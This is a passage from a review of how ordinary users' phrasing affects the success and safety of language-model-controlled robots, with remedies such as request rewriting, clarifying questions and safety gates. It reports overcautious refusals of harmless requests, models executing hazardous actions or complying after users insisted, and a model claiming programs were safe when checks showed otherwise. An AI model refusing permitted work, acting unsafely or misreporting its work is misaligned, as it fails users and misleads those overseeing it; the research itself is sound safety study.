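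People usually leave out several kinds of information at once. For tasks with a common rule, more than half of the students' instructions stated an outcome, more than half used descriptions instead of names, and more than half described the steps collectively. π0.5 succeeded 9.2% of the time with commands that combined all three, and 4.3% of the time when the commands stated only an intent but were otherwise the same. With the full commands for longer tasks, it succeeded 23.5% of the time, so it could do at least some of these jobs when given the details people tend to omit.

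When a command expressed only an intent and contained none of the three components for any step, π0.5 still completed 18.8% of the tasks, half as many as with full commands. The scene probably supplied much of the missing information. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded 31.6% of the time with a blank instruction in LIBERO's Object suite, where the scene usually identifies the task, but only 5.8% in the Goal suite, where it doesn't. In another test there, the instruction told the robot *not* to do the task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Xu and Wu's success rates for vague commands may therefore overstate how much the model understood. The scene would probably help less in a cluttered kitchen with many possible tasks.

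All these tests took place in simulation. *RoboLab* reports that its results correlate with those of real-world benchmarks, which gives some support to the overall success rates. The correlation doesn't show that leaving out a destination would lower a real robot's success rate by the same 11 points.

### Why one step at a time works better

Even with full commands, π0.5 failed at more than three quarters of the longer tasks. To find out why, Xu and Wu kept the commands the same and changed only whether the model received them all at the start or one at a time. In the one-at-a-time version of a stacking task, the first command might be to put the blue cube on the red one, and the command for the green cube would come only after that.

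Giving the commands one at a time improved the results of all three models. π0-FAST gained the most, with its success rate rising from 8.2% to 19.5%. The DROID commands all three learned from are mostly short and describe a single action, so a list of four is unfamiliar even if each item is clear. The list also stays the same throughout the attempt, so the model has to work out from the images which steps are finished and which one comes next, and it may pick up the wrong block.

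Xu and Wu stress that the separate commands contain no extra information about the task, but their timing signals when to start the next step. The simulator checked whether each step was complete before issuing the next command, so the model never had to judge this for itself. If a step took too long, the system moved on so that one awkward object didn't use up all the time. Outside a simulator, a person or another program would have to watch the robot and make those decisions.

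After placing one object, a robot arm is often in a position where training demonstrations rarely start. When the researchers returned the arm to its usual starting position between steps, success rose by another 11.8 percentage points for π0.5 and 5.8 for Cosmos3-Edge. They suggest that Cosmos3-Edge gained less because it also predicts how the scene will look, which may help it cope with unfamiliar positions. The reset also opened the gripper, so some of the gain could come from releasing an object the arm was still holding.

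Language models that write robot programs can have similar trouble with lists. In *SkillComposer*, Woods and Seifi (2026) tested one that could call five basic functions, such as grasping or releasing an object. It always succeeded with simple requests such as "Grab a yellow fruit". It succeeded only 32% of the time with requests like "Pick up the sphere, move it to the right 50cm, then release it", although these included all the important details. Its programs for these requests averaged 1.7 function calls, while that example needs about three, so the model evidently left steps out.

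### Talking to a robot instead of a person

Xu and Wu had the students address another person because people who know they are talking to a robot may become more literal. The students' instructions therefore show well what people would like to be able to say, but they may exaggerate how much people would leave out with a real robot. In *Let's do that first!*, Marge, Gervits and colleagues (2020) found that people are significantly more direct about their intentions with robots than with other people, and that they build up their instructions bit by bit.

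People also adapt when a robot doesn't understand them. Woods and Seifi had 12 people with little or no experience of robotics or programming control a simulated care robot. In one condition, a language model turned each request into a program. In the other, the full SkillComposer system checked and revised the program before running it. Participants began with requests that covered several objects, such as "I want you to swap the positions of the knife and the spoon." On the first task, rearranging objects on a table, they succeeded 50% of the time with the simpler system and 92% with SkillComposer.

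With the simple system, participants gradually learned to ask for one action at a time. On the next task, preparing a meal, both systems reached 92%. Learning may not explain the whole improvement because the tasks were different, and with 12 people each percentage is based on very few cases. Participants still needed an average of 8.2 prompts to prepare the meal with the simple system, compared with 3.2 with SkillComposer. One participant started with "normal human language" but found that the simple system needed "very specific prompts".

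## Reliability and safety with untrained users

Woods and Seifi's participants needed practice before they knew how to phrase requests for the simpler system. A robot's published success rate rarely reflects that learning period, because it usually comes from tests with canonical instructions. For VLAs, these are often the same sentences the developers used in fine-tuning. Untrained users don't know those sentences, so the success rate they get is an average over whatever wordings they happen to use:

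average success = sum of (share of requests with a wording × success with that wording)

In Watts and Cui's tests on familiar tasks, π0.5 succeeded 97% of the time with canonical instructions and 47% with convoluted ones. Suppose one request in five is convoluted and the rest are canonical:

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 47% = 87%

Ten points may not sound like much, but people who rely on a robot make many requests. These are the chances of ten successes in a row:

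canonical wording only: 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%

one convoluted request in five: 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 25%

The one-in-five share is only an illustration, and most people's requests are less convoluted than Watts and Cui's prompts. But even with the more natural rewordings, where π0.5 succeeded 93.6% of the time, its chance of succeeding ten times in a row would be about 52%.

### Whose success rate?

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, so that one convoluted or failed request doesn't make the next one more likely. That is unrealistic, because people have habits. Someone who phrases one request awkwardly will probably do it again. The table compares two groups of users who send the same overall share of convoluted requests:

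| Measure | Everyone is convoluted one time in five | One person in five is always convoluted |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 87% | 87% |
| Success with the worse wording | 47% | 47% |
| Success of the worst-served user | 87% | 47% |
| Chance of ten successes in a row | 25% for everyone | 74% for most people, 0.05% for the rest |

Both groups have the same average and the same worst-wording score. Only the per-user figures show that, in the second group, the robot works well for four people and is nearly useless to the fifth. Calculating those figures requires many requests from each person. Dicke's students, for example, had one attempt per task, so his results can't show whether the same people kept failing.

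Worst-wording scores also depend on how many wordings the researcher tries. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an older model, Llama-2-70B-chat, averaged 29.18 with a single paraphrase, 13.95 with the worst of five and 9.38 with the worst of eleven. Random variation can produce some of this drop. A robot that succeeded 87% of the time with every wording would still fail at least once in 78% of tests that ran it once with each of eleven wordings. A worst-wording score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of wordings and runs.

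Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a ratio instead:

prompt robustness = success with paraphrases / success with the original wording

The ratio is capped at 1. For π0.5 with convoluted wording, it would be 0.47/0.97, or about 0.48. The ratio is easy to compare between models, but like other averages it can hide changes in opposite directions.

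Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as software agents that answered research questions or handled airline customers' requests. Most of the models coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but their sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely. The newest ones were generally only a little better. (The customer service test had just 26 tasks, so small differences between models on it mean little.)

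How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be a useful assistant, but may be unacceptable if it works alone.

### What each failure costs

A success rate also doesn't distinguish between harmless and dangerous failures. A kitchen robot asked to heat some soup might refuse, which is annoying but leaves the kitchen as it was. It might stop halfway, which is harmless if it hasn't touched anything but dangerous if it has already lit the stove. It might do the wrong task and heat the dog's food. Or it might heat the soup with a tea towel lying against the burner, which would pass a test that only checks the soup's temperature.

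The last kind of failure is common in *SafeMind* (2025), which tested models on household instructions with three or four steps. The instructions gave either no order or an unsafe one, so the model had to work out a safe order, such as putting water in the pot before turning on the stove. GPT-4o's plans completed 99.8% of these tasks but avoided the hazard in only 61.1%. Some of Weigelt and colleagues' participants also gave their steps in the wrong order.

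In another part of the same test, the instruction stated the safety limit, such as pouring in the oil within two steps of switching on the stove. GPT-4o's plans respected these limits 89.7% of the time. When an ordinary instruction was dangerous only because of something in the picture, such as a cat in the microwave, its plans were safe 19.1% of the time. The tasks differed, so the gap isn't purely an effect of stating the limit. It is still worrying for untrained users, few of whom would think to mention such a hazard in the prompt.

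*CATWAY* (2026) treats acting, asking and refusing as separate outcomes, each with its own downsides. It cites earlier work in which switching between equivalent phrasings changed how often an agent acted by tens of percentage points. If a rewording makes the agent act more often, its successes and accidents may both increase. Users may welcome the change, since one user study cited in the paper found that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses. Vision-language-action models already tend to try, even when the request is impossible. In the Delft study, planning models also hit obstacles far more often than they refused.

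Giving each failure a cost doesn't completely solve the problem, because an average can still hide rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score this way:

safety = 1 − (chance of breaking a safety rule × average severity)

The researchers give a minor violation a severity of 0.25 and a major one a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99 for safety, and so does one that commits a major violation in 1%. The first might put a knife back in the wrong drawer, while the second might leave the gas on. For this reason, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate warning.

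### When the wording hides the danger

A model can refuse a dangerous request only if the words or the scene lead it to treat the request as dangerous. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, December 2024) tested how much the words matter by describing each of 100 dangerous household tasks at four levels of abstraction. The most concrete version of one task was to put eggs in the microwave and turn it on, and the most abstract was "Causing harm to property".

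Nine agents with different designs, all running on GPT-4, planned how to carry out each version in a simulated home. The table shows their average results and those of ReAct, a design that reasons before each step. The risk rate is the share of instructions for which GPT-4 judged that the plan would carry out the dangerous task.

| Wording | Refused, all nine | Refused, ReAct | Risk rate, all nine | Risk rate, ReAct |
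|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (concrete) | 5% | 19% | 56% | 70% |
| Level 2 | 8% | 24% | 38% | 59% |
| Level 3 | 14% | 35% | 25% | 52% |
| Level 4 (abstract) | 18% | 48% | 29% | 41% |

The agents refused most often when the wording was most abstract. But abstraction may not be the cause, because "Causing harm to property" also names the harm, while the request about the eggs doesn't. Everyday requests, like the one about the eggs, usually name the objects and leave out the danger, often because the user hasn't noticed it. Yin and colleagues didn't test requests that were vague without naming the harm, such as "warm up breakfast".

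Caution doesn't fully explain the falling risk rate. Five of the nine agents never refused anything, yet their risk rates also fell between levels 1 and 3, with KARMA's dropping from 54% to 22%. These agents probably just produced worse plans because they had less detail to work from, and a more capable planner would lose that accidental protection.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. A newer comparison in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) involves software agents, not robots, but isolates the wording better. In seven cases, an agent had a job to do with documents that were under a litigation hold, a legal duty to preserve material for a court case. The agent read either an explicit warning about the risk or a plain statement of the same facts. This is how often each model held back:

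| Model | Explicit warning | Facts only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 14% |

Only DeepSeek's result is statistically significant (p = 0.016, the chance of seven coin tosses all landing the same way), and seven cases can't give a much lower p-value. Still, all three models held back less when they had to infer the risk from the facts, and users who don't recognise a hazard can't warn the model about it.

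People also find a danger harder to spot when it is only implied. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) varies how obvious a harmful purpose is in the wording of robot instructions. Human readers spotted the purpose in all of the plainest versions and 82% of the subtlest.

Evidence of this kind is scarce. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 safety tests published up to March 2026. None was designed mainly to check whether an agent behaves consistently when the same request is worded differently.

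### The same request in chat and on a robot

The form of the model's answer may matter as well as the form of the request. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, April 2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. The models had to either refuse or reply with commands in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. On average, 54.4% of a model's responses violated medical ethics, according to a GPT-5.4 judge. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

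The models tended to refuse openly destructive instructions, such as dropping the emergency alarm panel on the floor, more often than instructions that resembled normal hospital work, such as turning up the oxygen on a life-support machine. A nurse might give the oxygen instruction for a good reason, so the model would need information about who was asking and whether a doctor had approved it, which rewording alone would not settle.

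The models were also too cautious, refusing an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. A patient whose request for water is refused may not know how to rephrase it.

Nakao and Takemoto suggest that having to answer in a structured format may itself weaken refusals, but they didn't test this, since every model used the same format. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) comes closer, with eleven tasks in which something in the scene makes an ordinary request dangerous. In one, a family member needs the chopping board and asks the robot to move the knife off it, but the only free space is a child's toy box. The requests never mention the danger, but the model always has enough information to identify it.

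Alt presented each task in six ways, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. Across six current models, the share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm. When the models had to answer with a plan of robot commands, the rate was 8 points higher than when they described in words what to do about the same picture. This fits Nakao and Takemoto's suggestion, but with eleven tasks the difference could be due to chance, and Alt also changed part of the input when changing the answer format.

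The overall rise came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10%. Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% with no clear trend. The safest models also seemed too cautious with harmless versions of the tasks.

In 73% of the unsafe cases, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. In some of these cases, the model first refused, and the user then insisted up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. After such insistence, models complied about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. An untrained user who thinks a refusal is silly might well insist, so a safety test that stops at the first refusal would miss some of the risk.

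Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, found a similar gap with five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. Seven models refused 73% of users' requests for text instructions, but only 19% of requests when the models controlled a simulated robot's grippers. Six of the models refused 18% of 612 attempts on a physical robot.

Spelling out what the can contained was not enough to make the robot-controlling models act on hazards they could identify in text. The text requests named the "compressed-air can", while the robot's instructions said only "the can". Even when given the same list of objects, the robot-controlling models refused only 18% of the time, and never refused the burner task. In the real-robot trials where a model went ahead with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, fire or explosion, although the same models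 cited these hazards in text.

The two studies disagree about proprietary models. All seven that Sun and colleagues tested refused less when they controlled a robot, whereas Alt found no measurable increase in unsafe actions among the three he tested. Both studies included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The tasks, prompts and scoring also differed. Both studies used only one main wording per task, and a few rewordings might change the results.

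### What happens with members of the public

The best evidence on untrained users comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having an illness described in writing. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search.

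| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing care, and did worse at naming medical conditions. Anyone who had tested only the models would have expected their users to do better at both.

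Some of the loss came from what users told the model. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with at least 90% when they had the full description. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, though in seven of those the user supplied more symptoms later. Wording may have mattered as well. Two people sent very similar messages describing a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, though random variation could also explain the difference.

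The rest of the loss came afterwards, when people didn't pick the correct suggestion from the ones they received. A robot that acts by itself skips this step, so the medical results probably overstate the loss it would have. But the user also can't ignore a bad suggestion before the robot carries it out.

The participants were not really ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and medical case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their scores barely predicted which cases real people would find difficult. This result for simulated patients is likely to remain relevant for longer, because so many robot studies rely on wordings generated by language models.

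Xu and Wu found that people could hardly tell generated robot instructions from human ones, but their test compared sentences one at a time. Each generated sentence can sound natural while the set as a whole covers too narrow a range of what people say, particularly when a request goes wrong and the user has to try again.

There appear to be no published field data on how often untrained people's wording causes a robot to fail, damage something or injure someone. The closest evidence comes from workshops and simulations, such as Dicke's study of engineering students and Woods and Seifi's study with 12 people. Sun and colleagues used a physical robot, but wrote the instructions themselves. Yin and colleagues based their list of household hazards partly on ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, but they cite the 2014 edition, which was published years before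 language models began to control robots.

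## Ways to make the result depend less on phrasing

To make a robot's actions depend less on phrasing, developers can train the model on more varied language, rewrite the request before the model receives it, work out or ask what the user meant, and check the plan before the robot carries it out.

### Training on more varied language

The obvious remedy for a model that has learned from too few wordings is to train it on more. Zhang and Yu tested this at Amazon on customer messages in *Mind the Gap* (2025). A language model rated customers' messages to human staff as 14.5% more polite and 5.3% more grammatical than their messages to chatbots, but no more informative. A chatbot trained on conversations between people therefore has to handle blunter messages than the ones it learned from.

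Zhang and Yu took 13,000 messages to human staff and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite them in two styles. The "minimal" version of a request for help with a trip was "paris next month. flights hotels?", while the "enriched" version began with "Good afternoon!" and ended with thanks. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each set of messages and on all of them together, then tested how well it identified what the customer wanted in 1,357 real messages to chatbots. They also tried rewriting blunt chatbot messages to resemble messages to staff, instead of changing the training.

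| Approach | Change in accuracy, relative to training on the original messages |
|---|---|
| Train on original, minimal and enriched messages | +2.9% |
| Train on enriched messages only | −1.8% |
| Train on minimal messages only | −2.6% |
| Train on original messages, rewrite at the time of use | −1.9% |

Training on the minimal messages alone did worst, although they were meant to imitate how people write to chatbots. Zhang and Yu conclude that variety matters more than matching one style. But the mixed training set combined the other three, so it was also larger, and the study didn't compare it with an equally large set in a single style. The gain is also modest. Amazon didn't release the actual accuracy, but if it started at 80%, a relative gain of 2.9% would mean about 31 more correct answers out of 1,357.

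Varied wording is easy to add to a robot's training data because the recorded movements stay the same and only their labels change. Watts and Cui estimate that fine-tuning on rewordings improved π0's success rate with naturally phrased requests by a relative 20%. They also cite a study by Kirouane and colleagues in which training on seven phrasings per task roughly halved the sensitivity to phrasing. But a single edit could still change π0's success rate by up to 61 percentage points. Retraining also requires access to the model's weights, which someone who buys a finished robot may not have.

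### Rewriting the request

Watts and Cui's own remedy leaves the robot model unchanged and translates each request into wording that the model handles well. It has three stages:

1. **Score many phrasings.** For eight simulated tasks, they ran each phrasing 36 times and recorded how often the robot succeeded. For about 200 other tasks, which they couldn't simulate, they compared the gripper movements that the model predicted with those in recorded demonstrations. This produced 5,453 scored pairs of task and phrase.
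2. **Turn the scores into rules.** Claude models examined the results and wrote 10 to 20 rules. One was to keep "plate" and never replace it with "dish". Another changed "onto" to "on".
3. **Rewrite once.** Before the robot moves, one model examines the request and a picture of the scene and writes out its reasoning. Another model uses this reasoning and the rules to rewrite the request.

On twelve tasks not used to write the rules, rewriting raised π0's success rate by 16 to 27% in relative terms, depending on the set of phrasings and the model that did the rewriting. For requests from ordinary people, rewriting by Claude raised the success rate from 23% to about 28%, still well below the 36.1% that π0 achieved with canonical instructions. Rewriting by a model without the detailed rules raised it to about 25%, so slightly less than half of the gain came from rewriting in general.

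For π0.5, the rules raised success on tasks in its fine-tuning set from 93.6% to 97.8%, which removed about two thirds of the failures, but they made no difference on other tasks. Much of the gain probably came from replacing "hot plate" and similar terms with "stove", which raised success by 45 percentage points on about nine of the 200 test phrases. If all nine were for tasks in the fine-tuning set, that replacement alone could account for nearly the whole improvement.

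The rewriting takes about 12 seconds with Claude, 20 with Gemini and 4 with a small model running locally. That delay is tolerable before a long chore but annoying before a command like "stop". The rules also describe how one robot model responds to phrasing, so a developer would have to repeat the scoring for another model. Some effects, such as that of calling an eggplant "purple", vary between tasks, so no fixed rule can cover them.

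Rewriting can also lower the success rate of requests that already work. When a model without the detailed rules rewrote the canonical instructions, π0's success rate fell from 36.1% to 30.5%, though there were only twelve instructions. The rate was even lower, 26.4%, with CoVer, an existing method that chooses among 40 combinations of rewording and movement at every step. CoVer also did worse than no rewriting on the comparison's two other sets of phrasings.

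A more serious risk is that the rewrite changes the meaning. In Zhang and Yu's example, the customer was planning a "trip" and wanted "good flight and hotel options". Claude's enriched version asks for the "best deals" on a "vacation", although it was told to preserve the meaning. Someone going to a conference might care much more about the hotel's location than its price.

Rewriting also can't supply information that the user never gave. Suppose two people in identical kitchens both type "put the mug away", but one means the cupboard and the other means the dishwasher. The rewriting model receives the same words and the same picture both times, so it can't tell which place is meant. If it writes "put the mug in the cupboard", it is guessing, and the guess is now harder to detect because the robot receives a clear instruction.

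### Adding a demonstration or a list of steps

When an instruction is vague, the user's own movements can supply the missing information. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combined vague instructions with demonstrations in which a person guides the robot's arm by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations to learn a reward function, a formula that scores how good each situation is. The robot then chooses the path with the highest total score.

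Suppose a user guides a robot arm carrying a mug around a laptop and says "Stay away". The words don't specify what to avoid. The curved path doesn't settle it, because it might also have kept the mug close to a person or far from the edge of the table. Hwang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the words, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between its endpoints. GPT-5 could infer from the difference between the paths that the user meant "Stay away from the laptop".

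GPT-4o then marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene mattered for that instruction. For the laptop, these would be the positions of the laptop and the robot's hand. The training procedure minimises:

total loss = failure to explain the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

The weight λ sets how strongly the procedure discourages the reward function from depending on irrelevant details. An ordinary language-conditioned method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations as this procedure to perform about as well.

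GPT-5's clarifications included the correct meaning only 76.4% of the time, even though the vague instructions in this test were fairly simple, with just one object or person to approach or avoid. Hwang and colleagues then trained the robot's reward function on the most accurate of five rounds of clarifications, so the later results are somewhat optimistic.

The main drawback is the work of recording demonstrations. For the experiment with a real robot arm, two experts recorded 1,200 of them, covering 50 preferences. (MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* gives the number of demonstrations as 50, apparently a mix-up with the number of preferences.) That effort could be worthwhile for a preference that applies every day, such as keeping drinks away from computers, but it makes little sense for a single request to put a mug away.

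Li and Porfirio's Distill starts instead from a list of steps that the user builds from a menu. The software removes the unnecessary steps, and the user then chooses, for each remaining step, whether the action itself matters or only its result. For example, if the doctor just needs to end up with the ibuprofen, a nurse could hand it over. Finally, the user marks which steps can happen in any order.

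In the group with set goals, the benefit was clearest when Li and Porfirio moved the objects around the simulated hospital. The robot needed 25.1 actions on average to follow the original lists and 17.8 to follow the final versions. These averages leave out the seven of 28 people whose lists didn't achieve both goals.

Distill takes the user through five screens, which is a lot of work for one delivery. It removes redundant steps but doesn't detect mistaken ones. If the user selects the wrong patient, the shorter plan will still deliver the medicine to that patient.

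### Asking the user

Asking a question can get the missing detail with much less effort. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides statistically when to ask. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's uncertain scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

The developers first run the model on practice requests with known answers. They might find that the correct option scores at least 0.2 in 90% of these requests. For a new request, the robot then keeps every option that scores 0.2 or more. If "use the plastic bowl" scores 0.55 and "use the metal bowl" scores 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which to use. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.05, it uses the plastic bowl without asking.

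The 90% guarantee holds on average, and only if new requests resemble the practice ones. This is a problem when engineers write the practice requests but untrained people use the robot. Changing the wording can also shift the scores, so the robot might ask one person about the bowl but not ask another person.

More recent systems pay closer attention to the scene. "Pick up the cup" is clear when there is one cup, but not when there are none or three. Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, had a model list the objects, their properties and their positions relative to each other. A language model can then look up how many objects fit the description:

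matches = objects in the scene with every property that the request mentions

The robot can act if there is exactly one match, but should ask if there are none or several. In simulated tabletop tasks, this approach detected ambiguity at least 4% better than earlier methods. It improved success by at least 4% with one robot and 15% with several robots that each saw only part of the scene.

It is harder to teach a model that controls movement directly to ask questions. In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one part of their system on 1,150 generated dialogues to ask questions such as which fruit to put on the plate. When they then trained that part on movements, it completely lost this ability. They prevented this by freezing that part after the dialogue training and training only the parts that produce movement. The finished system outperformed existing ones on 11 tasks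 with a real robot arm. However, the training dialogues covered the same four types of task as the test, so the results don't establish that the system would notice an unfamiliar kind of ambiguity.

Simply telling a language model to ask when it is unsure doesn't work well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing detail. They used reinforcement learning to teach both skills. One reward depends on whether the request really was ambiguous. Another measures how useful the user's reply was:

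information gain = log probability of the correct answer with the reply − log probability without it

A question like "cupboard or dishwasher?" could score much higher on this measure than "Could you tell me more?", which would usually score low. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a household robot that offers such choices and never fills in a missing action or location by itself. It suggests only actions it can perform and places that exist in the home, which also helps users who don't know what it can do.

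People also ask questions partway through a task. In a building task, human builders often paused to check with questions like "is this right?", but the language models in the study never did, according to *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025). A robot that held up a mug and asked "this one?" would spare the user from describing it.

Every question costs some time and patience, so it's worth asking only when:

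chance of a wrong guess × cost of the mistake > cost of the interruption

A 10% chance of misunderstanding a command justifies a clarifying question if the model might throw away the wrong papers, but hardly if it might bring the wrong mug. Weighing the risk this way fails when the model underestimates its chance of error. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models overestimate how well they understand vague commands. In its user study, targeted questions brought the results closer to what people intended, although the system hasn't yet controlled robots in changing real-world settings.

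### Checking the request and the movement

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which combines questions to the user with a safety check. A language model lists the possible hazards of a command, given the surroundings and the available information about the person. Ordinary software then matches these hazards to a library of safety conditions and follows fixed rules to reject the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, ask the user if critical information is missing, and otherwise let the command through.

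An approved command comes with a "contract" of conditions. Some must hold throughout the task, some must hold before a particular action, and others make the robot stop immediately. The software checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves and keeps checking while the robot works.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with four alternatives on 230 commands. SELP and RoboGuard are existing safety systems that can only accept or reject a command.

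| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands that led to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | – |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | – |

SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands, though with that sample size the true rate could still be around 3%. It did less well with ambiguous commands, settling more than 70% of them without asking. GPT-4o alone asked about almost all of the ambiguous commands, but also about 48% of the safe ones. Untrained users would probably find so many questions exhausting and might start agreeing to everything.

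In a separate simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks. The test included no harmless tasks, so a gate that blocked everything would have done equally well. Obi and colleagues didn't test whether SafeGate reaches the same decision when the same command is worded differently. SafeGate's rules are fixed, but they operate on a list of hazards that a language model produced from the user's words. If the model finds a hazard that isn't in the library, the system asks the user to create a new safety template, which is a lot to expect from someone making an everyday request.

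*RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) checks a robot arm's movement, so the results don't depend on how the user phrased the request. GPT-4o writes a program for the arm, and the software runs it in simulation to check for five problems: collisions, high joint speeds, fast movements with the fingers pointing forward, excessive use of space, and places where the arm could pinch someone. The user can press "Fix" to send a warning back to GPT-4o, which then revises the program.

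Putting the same rules in the prompt was less effective than checking the programs externally. The model often wrote that it had made the program safe when the simulated movement still broke the rules. Programs written with the rules in the prompt averaged 6.3 out of 10 for quality, compared with 7.7 for programs revised after the external checks. The external checks also led to more attempts per task, five instead of an average of 2.3, which may explain part of the gain.

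Eighteen people then programmed the arm for three tasks, nine with the checks and nine without. The checks raised the average score from 5.56 to 6.78 on the first task and from 5.44 to 6.67 on the second. On the third and hardest task, the gain was larger but could easily be due to chance. The scores were based on the same five checks that had helped one of the groups, so they don't show whether an independent safety expert would have found the programs safer. They also don't measure whether the robot did what the user wanted. One participant complained that a fix kept the arm from hitting an object but left it stuck, when it should have gone over the object. Pinch points remained a problem after repeated revisions.

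### Can a non-expert spot the error?

Showing people the plan as a last check can help when they can recognize the error. Anyone who wanted a part picked up can see that "stop beside the part" is wrong, but few people can tell from a program that a joint will move too fast.

Some evidence is encouraging. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), people, some of them new to robot programming, asked a language model to adjust a robot's plan, for example to pour less water. They rated three of the model's changes as unsatisfactory, restored the earlier plan and then got the result they wanted. But the ratings include only errors that people noticed, and the bad changes were easy to undo, while some mistakes, such as spilling water, can't be undone.

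In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) measured how well people could predict whether a robot's plan would succeed. Their software turns a robot's map of its surroundings into a simulation. Participants watched a video of either the map or the simulated robot carrying out the plan. One faulty plan had a one-armed robot pick up every block before putting any down. For plans that failed because an action was impossible at that point, the simulation improved people's judgements by up to 18% on average.

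That gain is smaller than it sounds, because the simulation could display an error message for this type of failure, and participants sometimes only had to read it. Software can use the same feedback without a person, and doing so raised the success of plans from three GPT-5 models by about 39% on average. So it makes sense to have software check for impossible actions and have people judge whether the final result is what they wanted.

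Even that judgement is unreliable. In Li and Porfirio's group with set goals, the seven faulty plans were no closer to the goals after users reviewed them. The review screen only let users keep or remove existing steps, so they had to go back to add a forgotten goal. Li and Porfirio call the benefit of the review uncertain, but would keep it so that users retain control.

Convenience also discourages careful checking. One RoboCritics participant admitted to "being kind of lazy" and pressing the fix buttons without reading the changes. If a confirmation screen appears before every task, users will probably approve it without reading it too. A short question about the one doubtful detail, such as "Throw away the papers on the left?", is harder to approve by habit than a list of twelve steps.

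### Training people or adapting machines

Training users works with a robot's existing software. People can learn to name the object and the destination, and to give one step at a time if the robot handles lists badly. They also know things that no model can infer, as Onagh and Nayebi's study showed when a demanding template roughly halved the number of tests that programs failed. Li and Porfirio similarly argue for helping people express their intentions more clearly, so that the robot has less to guess.

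People can be trained to mention the destination, but they can't be expected to know that "hot plate" fails where "stove" works. Such habits would also become useless with the next model. Watts and Cui argue that ordinary users shouldn't have to match the wording a robot learned from, and Kim and colleagues argue that they shouldn't need expertise in planning and controlling a robot's motion. Hwang, quoted by MIT AeroAstro, doesn't want people to have to spell out every detail.

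Adapting the robot costs more at the start, but one improvement can help every user, even those who make only one request. A warehouse can give its staff a morning's training in phrasing requests, but a hospital can't train every patient who wants a glass of water. The stronger case is for making developers handle differences in synonyms, tone and grammar, and asking users only for facts and preferences that the robot can't get any other way.

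None of these studies compared the two approaches with equal effort put into each. Woods and Seifi's experiment with a care robot comes closest, because users of the simpler system caught up in success rate but still needed more prompts.
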